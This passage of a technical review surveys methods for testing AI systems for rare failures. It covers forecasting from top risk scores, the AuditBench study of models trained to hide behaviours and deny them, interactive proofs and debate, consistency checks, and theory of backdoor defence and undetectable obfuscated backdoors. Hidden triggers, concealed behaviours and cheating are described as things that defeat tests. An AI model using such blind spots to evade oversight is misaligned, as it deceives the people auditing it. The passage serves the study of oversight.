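where *C* depends on *a* and *b*. The tester fits the straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million replies, and the most dangerous in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The logarithm of 1/*Q* has fallen by a third. Under the formula, it falls by another third each time *n* grows tenfold, so the forecast is about one reply in 460 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and one in 60 for the most dangerous in 100,000.

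Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measuring how likely several Claude models were to reveal how to make them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. Fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores did worse. It made the more dangerous mistake of underestimating the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

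The Gumbel method more accurately forecast what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of thousands. In another test, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that a company might give a model. They forecast the highest probability, across those instructions, that the model would choose a power-seeking or similar option in a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

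Forecasting rare failures from a sample's highest scores assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that the worst failures in use are more extreme cases of what the sample already contains. A planted trigger violates the second assumption even if the first holds. Suppose two models are identical, except that one always misbehaves on a trigger that appears in one query in ten million. A sample of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not contain the trigger, so both models will have the same ten highest scores and get the same forecast. Over a billion queries, the trigger will cause about 100 failures that the forecast leaves out.

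*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes a different approach to unreliable forecasts by fine-tuning the model itself so that extrapolation from its risk scores is more accurate. This requires the developer's cooperation, which a developer hiding a trigger would not give.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

The methods so far require the tester to name the failure in advance, such as a fall or a recipe for a poison. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who are told only that something may be wrong. The researchers trained versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented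 documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

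With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools let it write the beginning of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or have the target continue a piece of text outside any conversation. The auditor did no better with these tools, partly because it used them badly. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

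Success rose sharply when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results. The rates reached 58.0% for text continuation, 53.2% for writing the user's message and 51.6% for starting the reply. Part of this gain may come from the larger number of queries, because the limit on the auditor's writing didn't include what the tools returned.

Having a model write the user's message worked especially well with the one that flattered Anthropic's staff. That model often invented a user who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how it treated people from different companies. The auditor found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the flattery through chat alone, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped.

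Those white-box tools performed worse overall than the best black-box ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the auditor slightly worse. One tool that altered activations to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3% across all models, because targets often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

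The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool raised success on this group by more than 2.1 percentage points, and success averaged only 22.2% across all tools.

The auditor's difficulty with these behaviours was thinking of the right hypothesis, as with the sycophancy that four kinds of audit had missed. The behaviours were neither extremely rare nor computationally hidden. Someone who knew a behaviour could write scenarios that brought it out, as Sheshadri and colleagues did to check that their training had worked. In one case, the hidden behaviour was that a model grew more and more enthusiastic as it talked. The auditor had summaries of earlier conversations that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy.

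The results may not apply to other systems. All the main tests used versions of one model, and a narrow behaviour that was deliberately trained can leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. A more capable auditor might also use the tools better.

### How much testing is there compared with use?

Jones and colleagues write that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while people send language models billions of queries a day. A model that receives a billion queries a day handles as many in one day as a million tests of 1,000 queries each. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts, but Eshra and colleagues note that even these estimates become imprecise when the behaviours are rare enough.

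Forecasting covers part of this gap, but nobody has checked it over the full range. The ten highest scores from 1,000 queries span only one factor of ten, from the most dangerous query in 100 to the most dangerous in 1,000. Extending the line through those scores to a billion queries means going six more factors of ten, and Jones and colleagues tested no more than three. They expect the longer extrapolation to work too, but checking it directly would require generating up to billions of queries.

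More computing power would allow more queries, but some tests are also limited by time and human labor. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. One car traveling at 50 miles an hour would take 228 years to cover that distance, and each test car needs a human supervisor. Their failure predictor helps by reducing the number of real test runs.

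Tests of long tasks also take a lot of human work. METR's higher estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 270 hours, counted cheating as success. But even if a model doesn't cheat, checking an estimate that long requires tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. People have to write these tasks and then complete them to time them. Timing one person on each of 100 such tasks would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, however fast the evaluator's computers were.

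## Can a weak tester check the answers of a stronger system?

A tester who has to redo each task to judge the answer needs about as much time or computing power as the system under test. For some tasks, though, checking an answer takes less work than finding it. For example, the prime factors of a large number may be infeasible to find, but multiplying them together confirms the answer. Testers can also check many answers that are harder to confirm directly, by asking further questions or by setting two systems against each other. Depending on the method, a passed check may be evidence that a particular answer is correct or only that the system's answers are accurate on average.

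### How to check a matrix product without computing it

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns directly takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers, or 10¹² for *n* = 10,000. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check whether a matrix *C* really is the product of *A* and *B*. The tester picks a column *r* of *n* random bits and checks whether

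$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

Multiplying *B* by *r* gives a single column, and multiplying *A* by that column gives another, so the tester never multiplies two full matrices. The check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, or 3 × 10⁸ here.

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a system returns 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner. With *r* = (1, 1), the left side of the check is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the zero cancels the column that contains it.

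A wrong product passes each check with probability at most 1/2. If the entry in row *i* and column *j* is wrong, changing only the *j*th random bit changes the difference between the two sides in row *i*, so that difference can't be zero for both values of the bit. Twenty independent checks therefore all miss the error with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is below one in a million. They take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, or 0.6% of the number the direct method takes.

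The system has to return *C* before the tester picks *r*, because anyone who knew *r* could construct a wrong matrix that passes. The tester doesn't need to know anything else about the system, and the check works even if the system's builder planted a trigger. Each check covers only one product, but it takes so little computation that the tester can run it on every product the system returns. Even if the system rarely fails, the tester will almost always reject a wrong product when one appears.

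### Programs that help to check themselves

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea. Their program checker receives a program and one input, and may run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept its answer. If its answer on the given input is wrong, the checker must report a fault with high probability. The checker must take less time than solving the task, so that it can't solve the task itself.

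Suppose a program compares two diagrams of dots and lines and reports that they differ, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. Nobody knows how to give a short written proof of every such claim. But the tester can toss a coin to choose one diagram, shuffle its dots, and ask the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the diagrams differ, a correct program always answers yes when the coin chose the first and no when it chose the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin, so the program's answer fails this test half of the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in a million.

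Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld then showed how to test a program's average accuracy with very few known answers, or none. Their best-known self-test is for parities, which are the linear functions over bits. The tester picks two random inputs *x* and *y* and checks whether

$$f(x)\oplus f(y)=f(x\oplus y).$$

Every parity passes. A function that differs from every parity on at least a share ε of the inputs fails each trial with probability at least ε. To see why, write the outputs as +1 and −1 again and let *c*_S be the average of *f*(*x*)χ_S(*x*). This is 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which *f* and the parity χ_S disagree. The squares of the *c*_S add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes can't exceed the largest *c*_S, and

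$$\Pr[\text{fail}]=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\sum_S c_S^3\Bigr)\ge\tfrac12\bigl(1-\max_S c_S\bigr)\ge\varepsilon.$$

If ε is 1%, 461 trials with three queries each show with 99% confidence that the function is not a parity. This figure is cautious, because any of the three queries may hit a wrong output, so a function exactly 1% away from the nearest parity fails about 3% of trials.

Passing the test shows that *f* is close to some parity, which may be the wrong one. Any two different parities disagree on half of the inputs, so about twenty known answers to random inputs would reveal a wrong parity. The test certifies only average accuracy, so it would miss an exception on one input in a billion. But once a tester knows that *f* is close to the right parity, the self-corrector described earlier recovers the correct answer even on the exceptional input.

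These methods depend on an equation that relates the right answers for different inputs to one another. No efficient tester can use such an equation for a pseudorandom function, because a truly random function would fail the check and the tester could then tell the two apart. For tasks such as giving legal advice, nobody knows of a suitable equation.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied a harder case, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may adapt each lie to the questions so far. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which the verifier can only read. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions that the prover can't predict. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than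 a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The coin-tossing check of the two diagrams meets this standard, as long as the prover can't see the coin.

The most useful building block is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial *g* over every way of setting its *n* variables to 0 or 1:

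$$H=\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}}g(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

With 100 variables, this sum has about 10³⁰ terms. Both parties keep only remainders after division by a large prime *p*, and they proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up *g* over all the variables except the first and sends the result, a polynomial *g*₁(*X*) in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H*, picks a random number *r*₁ below *p*, and asks the prover to defend *g*₁(*r*₁) as the value of the remaining sum with the first variable set to *r*₁.
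3. They repeat this for each of the other variables.
4. At the end there is nothing left to add up, and the verifier computes *g*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) and compares it with the prover's last claim.

Take *g* = 2*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂ and *p* = 101. The true sum is 4, and the honest first message is 2*X* + 1. A prover who claims that the sum is 5 has to send something else, such as *X* + 2, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 and passes the first check. If the verifier then picks *r*₁ = 10, the prover has to defend a value of 12 when the true one is 21. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover is left with a true value to defend only if the verifier happens to pick the one crossing point out of 101 numbers.

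If no variable appears in *g* with a power above *k*, a false claim passes all the rounds with probability at most *nk*/*p*. For *n* = 100 variables, *k* = 3 and a prime *p* near 2⁶¹, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁶. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a computer-checkable proof of the protocol's security.

In 1992 Adi Shamir used such methods to show that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. A polynomial-time verifier can check the answer, but the honest prover may need exponential time to find it.

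Later proof systems keep the honest prover's work polynomial. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reports that in the best known result of this kind, the verifier takes about *S*² steps to check a computation that needs memory *S*, apart from factors that grow slowly with the computation's running time. Producing the proof can add little to the prover's work. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) puts the overhead of two well-known systems at a constant or logarithmic factor.

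More efficient proof systems, called arguments, are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Here the cryptographic assumptions help the tester, because now the prover would have to solve an infeasible problem to cheat.

Each of these guarantees covers one answer to an exactly specified question. They fail in general if the computation consults a black box, such as a person who judges whether a paragraph is misleading. Suppose the answer is "yes" if an odd number of a million such judgments are positive. A prover who misreports one judgment reverses the answer, and a verifier would have to repeat nearly all the judgments to notice.

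Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single prover is still enough if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small share of the judgments are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the judgments. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the verifier needs a number of judgments proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of errors the output tolerates. For a tolerance of 1%, the verifier would need on the order of hundreds of judgments, even if the whole computation used a million.

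### Checking a trained model

Testers often need to check how accurate a trained model is. In 2021 Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. An untrusted prover offers a model, and a verifier with a little data of its own has to decide whether the model is nearly as accurate as the best one in its class.

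For one class of models, checking a model takes far fewer examples than training one, while for another class it takes almost as many. Checking can also work for functions that are combinations of a few parities. The prover finds a good model by asking questions of its choice, and the verifier checks that model using only random examples, though nobody knows how to find such a model efficiently from random examples alone.

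A prover can also do most of the labelling of test data. To measure a model's error to within η, the verifier in *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) sends the prover about 1/η² unlabelled examples and secretly mixes in about 1/η whose labels it already knows. For a margin of one percentage point, that means about 10,000 unlabelled examples and 100 known ones, ignoring constant factors. The prover can't tell the two kinds apart, so if it mislabels 1% of the examples, the verifier catches it 63% of the time with 100 known examples and 95% of the time with 300. This method measures average accuracy, so a rare trigger in the model would hardly change the result.

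Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed in 2024 to train models that prove each answer separately. They tried this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, it can add the numbers 4 and −5 as a proof, because

$$4\times252-5\times198=18.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The verifier only has to check that this equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers.

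Such "self-proving" models come with two guarantees. The verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer, for any input and any model, even a malicious one. The model will also prove its correct answers, but only on most inputs of the kind it trained on. In the experiments, a small transformer failed to prove many of its correct answers after basic training. It failed on far fewer once the training examples included intermediate steps of the calculation.

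A user who rejects every unproved answer is protected even against a backdoor, which could make the user refuse answers but almost never accept a wrong one. The bank in the earlier example lacks this protection because nobody can write an exact verifier for creditworthiness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that PAC verification and self-proving models both rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies trained verifiers instead.

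### Debate between two systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using two competing systems for questions that depend on human judgment. One system defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person decides which one wins. Suppose the first system has written a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single call to a software library. The judge may end up checking only which version of the library is installed.

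In a debate about a long computation, the first debater states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain a mistake, and the second debater picks a half that does. After 40 halvings, a dispute about a trillion steps has narrowed to one step, which the judge can check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, if both debaters play perfectly. Interactive proofs with one prover are just as powerful for exact problems, but the debate theorem also holds when the steps include black-box judgments.

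The judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of *s* logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its two inputs, which comes to

$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits, or 43 for a trillion gates. This counts only the judge's reading. Alice still has to write a trillion bits, and Bob has to find the wrong one.

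### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To win, Bob must pick a range that contains one, then a smaller range within it, and so on, so he would have to factor the number.

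*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this also happened when people debated in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano improved the rules in other ways but had no solution to this problem.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Bob names one faulty step, and the number of human judgments needed to settle the dispute doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

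However, a constant number can still be large. If people's judgments vary, the judge has to estimate how often they would approve the disputed step. This takes about 20 million judgments with the constants printed in the protocol and the most favourable whole-number value of the sensitivity parameter. A machine-checked version uses different constants. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written for human readers may also be far too long for a model to produce.

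In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to short arguments but give Bob an easier job. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim to continue with and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. A human judges the last claim, and Alice's reward is proportional to the error she has exposed.

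Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one is false, so each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument fails. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, but Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1, so she gains little. If she hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, she gains even less.

Bob can always find good enough estimates with a moderate amount of extra computation. The estimates only have to be outcome indistinguishable from the truth, in the sense introduced earlier, under tests that Alice could carry out. But Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by expressing a little doubt about every part, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument to win. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

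A review in which two thirds of the studies favour a drug has ρ = 4. If a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, the review's conclusion always changes, even though each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong. An argument with a thousand steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,000.

For an argument that goes *d* levels deep, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least

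$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

If ρ is 4 and *d* is 10, that is one in four million, and Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's extra gains well below it. His work grows with the square of the precision he needs, which contributes a factor of more than 10¹³. It also grows with *q* times 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of claims at each level. That product is about 1,500 for three claims and ten billion for ten. The theorem shows that debate can work despite obfuscation, but the amount of computation it states is far from practical for arguments like these. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original version's definition of stability and corrected it for the July 2026 revision.

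If training succeeds under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers at least a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now a small target error rate. This guarantees only average accuracy, so she could still be wrong on every question that contains a trigger. A single debate can certify one answer, but only if the honest side can match its opponent and the judge makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, which people don't do.

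### Choosing the better of two black boxes

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues use two competing provers, at least one of which is honest, to choose between two black-box models. In their example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact. To find the right answer for even one case, the researcher may have to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. The provers have the means to do such experiments.

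The researcher can have both provers report the result of every experiment. If they ever disagree, the researcher repeats one disputed experiment to find out which prover lied, and relies on the other from then on. To compare the models' error rates to within one percentage point, the researcher would need on the order of 10,000 experiments without help, but only one with the provers' help.

Comparing two very accurate models is harder. Suppose they give yes-or-no answers, and one is wrong once in a million cases and the other twice. A random sample would need millions of cases to show the difference. But the difference comes entirely from cases where the models disagree, and in those cases the worse model is wrong at least two thirds of the time. Checking a hundred random disagreements would identify the worse model with more than 99.9% confidence.

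The researcher can't find these cases alone, and a dishonest prover might offer a biased selection. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a short debate about totals. One prover states how many disagreements there are among all possible inputs and in each half of them. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the other prover points to that half. They repeat this until only one input is left, which the researcher can check. Once the totals can be trusted, the researcher can pick a random position in the list of disagreements and confirm that the provers have returned the right case.

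When answers are either right or wrong, the researcher gets a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, except with a small probability that the researcher can choose. If some errors are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε. The provers can run all but one of the experiments and model queries, and the researcher's own computing time remains polynomial in the length of the inputs.

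A weak tester with strong helpers can therefore find rare differences. In the small system of the first section, the normal version and the one-exception version disagree on a single number. An honest prover who could go through all 2¹²⁸ inputs would find it, and the tester could confirm it. But Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the provers in general need exponential time for this kind of guarantee, even if they can read the models' full descriptions. The provers can be efficient in special cases, for example if each model depends on only a few known bits of the input.

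The tester must also be able to choose which cases to check and must know how likely each input is. A tester who gets only random labelled examples needs on the order of 1/η of them to compare the models to within η, however helpful the honest prover is. An accuracy of one in a million therefore requires about a million examples. The method also certifies only which model is better on average, and both may be bad.

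### Catching contradictions when nobody knows the answer

A tester who has neither an exact verifier nor an honest expert can still look for answers that can't all be right, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

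Leela Chess Zero is a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Playing the move Leela recommends should leave the rating about the same. In a test of 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%. When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, but in one example doing so changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by 69%.

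Letting the chess engine Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. In a separate test, a directed search found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events. They counted a contradiction as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

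| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts satisfy Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are long out of date, but one result matters for any model trained to pass such checks. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the answers to a question and its opposite fell to 2.9%, but those caused by rewording rose to 17.3%.

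In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed its decision. But when the researchers used the model's internals to find the fact it relied on most and reworded that one, half of the "no violation" decisions flipped.

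In a 2024 follow-up, Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, the trader can sell it both bets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. More consistent models tended to forecast more accurately, so the checks can give an indication of forecast quality before anyone knows what will happen.

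A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but passing a consistency check doesn't prove that any particular answer is right, that the answers are accurate on average, or that there are no rare failures. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance, whatever the conditions, passes the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule while knowing nothing about the future. The linearity test is also a consistency check, but a theorem guarantees that any function that nearly always passes it is close to a parity function. Nobody has a similar theorem for chess, forecasting or law, so a model that passes the checks in those areas may give answers that are consistent with each other but wrong.

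## What does access to the system's internals add?

A tester who can read a network's weights has, in principle, all the information needed to work out how the network will respond to any input, but that information is much harder to use than to obtain. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped the auditor less than the best black-box tools did. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a builder can alter some networks in ways that no efficient tester can detect, even from the weights. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues claimed a version of this result for certain networks that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power.

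These results are about testers who must decide whether somebody has tampered with a network, without knowing which input would reveal it. Monitoring the network in use is easier, because the monitor receives one input at a time and only has to determine whether that input is a trigger.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the monitor's job as a game. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The players first agree on a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, and the game then goes as follows:

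1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* by drawing one input from that source.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description, run it on other inputs, and then has to say which pair it is.

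A defender who guesses wins half of the time. The defender can do better only if the trigger is picked at random, after the attacker chooses *f* and before it chooses *f*\*. For example, suppose the class consists of functions that return 1 for a single input and 0 for all the rest. If the attacker could choose *f* after seeing the trigger *x*\*, it could choose the *f* that returns 1 at *x*\* and an *f*\* that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, it would see a function that returns 1 at a random input, and an unrelated input for which the function returns 0, so it could do no better than guess.

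In the actual game, the attacker must commit to *f* first. *f* then almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so *f*\* must output 1 there. The defender can win by rejecting any input whose output is 1.

### Why a rarer trigger is easier to catch

How well a defender can do in general depends on how varied the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number *d* for which some set of *d* inputs can receive all 2ᵈ possible patterns of answers from functions in the class. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*, and 0 otherwise" have VC dimension 1. Depending on *t*, such a rule can give any single number either answer, but none gives 3 a 1 and 5 a 0.

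Christiano and colleagues proved that the best winning probability for a defender with unlimited computing power is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Bigr),$$

where Θ(*d*ε) stands for a quantity within constant factors of *d*ε. So the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*. If ε is about 1/*d*, the attacker can use *d* inputs that can receive every pattern of answers, and change the answer to just one of them. The altered pattern belongs to the class too and looks no stranger than the original.

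A rarer trigger is harder to find in black-box testing, but rarity helps the defender in this game, because a function that departs from an ordinary one at a single random place has to be an unusual member of its class. For example, a network with a billion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2 to the power of 16 billion different functions, so its VC dimension is at most 16 billion. A defender with unlimited computing power could therefore recognise triggers much rarer than one input in 16 billion, which a black-box tester would be very unlikely to hit.

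The defender predicts what an ordinary function would output for the input in question. It draws a random sample of other inputs, records the function's outputs for them, and bases its prediction only on these. It repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender declares the input a trigger.

The samples have to be small enough to usually miss the altered inputs. If each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, at most one sample in five contains an input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. In 1994 David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a way to predict the answer to a random input from the answers to *m* − 1 others, with an error rate of at most *d*/*m*. If *d* is 100 and ε is one in ten million, each sample has about two million inputs. With several thousand votes, the defender then loses at most about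 0.015% of games.

The error rate of *d*/*m* is an average over random inputs, and it applies to the trigger only because the trigger was chosen at random. An attacker free to choose the trigger could look for an input that the method tends to get wrong.

### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. But if an efficient learner exists for the class, the defender can use its predictions instead, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. Like the earlier argument about what ordinary training can hide, this result relies on the defender's ability to learn whatever the developer could learn. The defense still takes a lot of computation, because in their proof it uses more than 900 votes to win 99% of games, and each vote requires training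 a new copy of the function from fresh samples.

For some classes, reading the description is far quicker than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, going left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the checks on the way to the leaf and reject the input if there are too many.

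To see why this works, suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and tests no bit twice on the same path. Let ε be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. So the chance that it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the trigger passes through *k*₁ questions in *f* and *k*₂ in *f*\*. Every input that agrees with the trigger on all of those bits follows the same two paths, so *f* and *f*\* differ on it as well. Such inputs make up at least a share 2 to the power −(*k*₁ + *k*₂) of the total, and the attacker may not exceed ε:

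$$2^{-(k_1+k_2)}\le 2^{-40},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k_1+k_2\ge 40.$$

Because the trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had committed to *f*, *k*₁ is below 20 at least 99.9% of the time, in which case *k*₂ must be above 20. A defender who runs the tree once and rejects every input that takes 20 or more questions will therefore be wrong in at most about 0.1% of games.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer. Such defences can be hard to design. For logical formulas, checking whether any part receives an unusual combination of values is not always enough. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, even though each of its parts receives every combination of values at least one time in eight on random inputs. Rewriting the formula makes the exception visible. Kearns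 and Valiant showed that no efficient learner can learn formulas in general if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, but nobody knows whether efficient defenders can handle them.

### What obfuscation hides from a reader

For programs in general, efficient defenders fail if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its text reveals as little as possible about how. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient reader can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

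The attacker's *f* is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function with one-bit answers. After learning the trigger *x*\*, the attacker "punctures" the secret key. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every input except *x*\*, where the right answer looks random to anyone who has only this key. The attacker then builds the altered program *f*\* from the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for *x*\*, and obfuscates that program too.

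The proof that no efficient defender can tell *f* from *f*\* uses a hypothetical third program, which contains the punctured key and the *correct* stored answer. This program computes the same function as *f*, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from *f*\* only in the one-bit stored answer, and nobody can efficiently tell whether that answer is correct without the original key. An efficient defender who has the program's entire text and the trigger therefore does only negligibly better than guessing.

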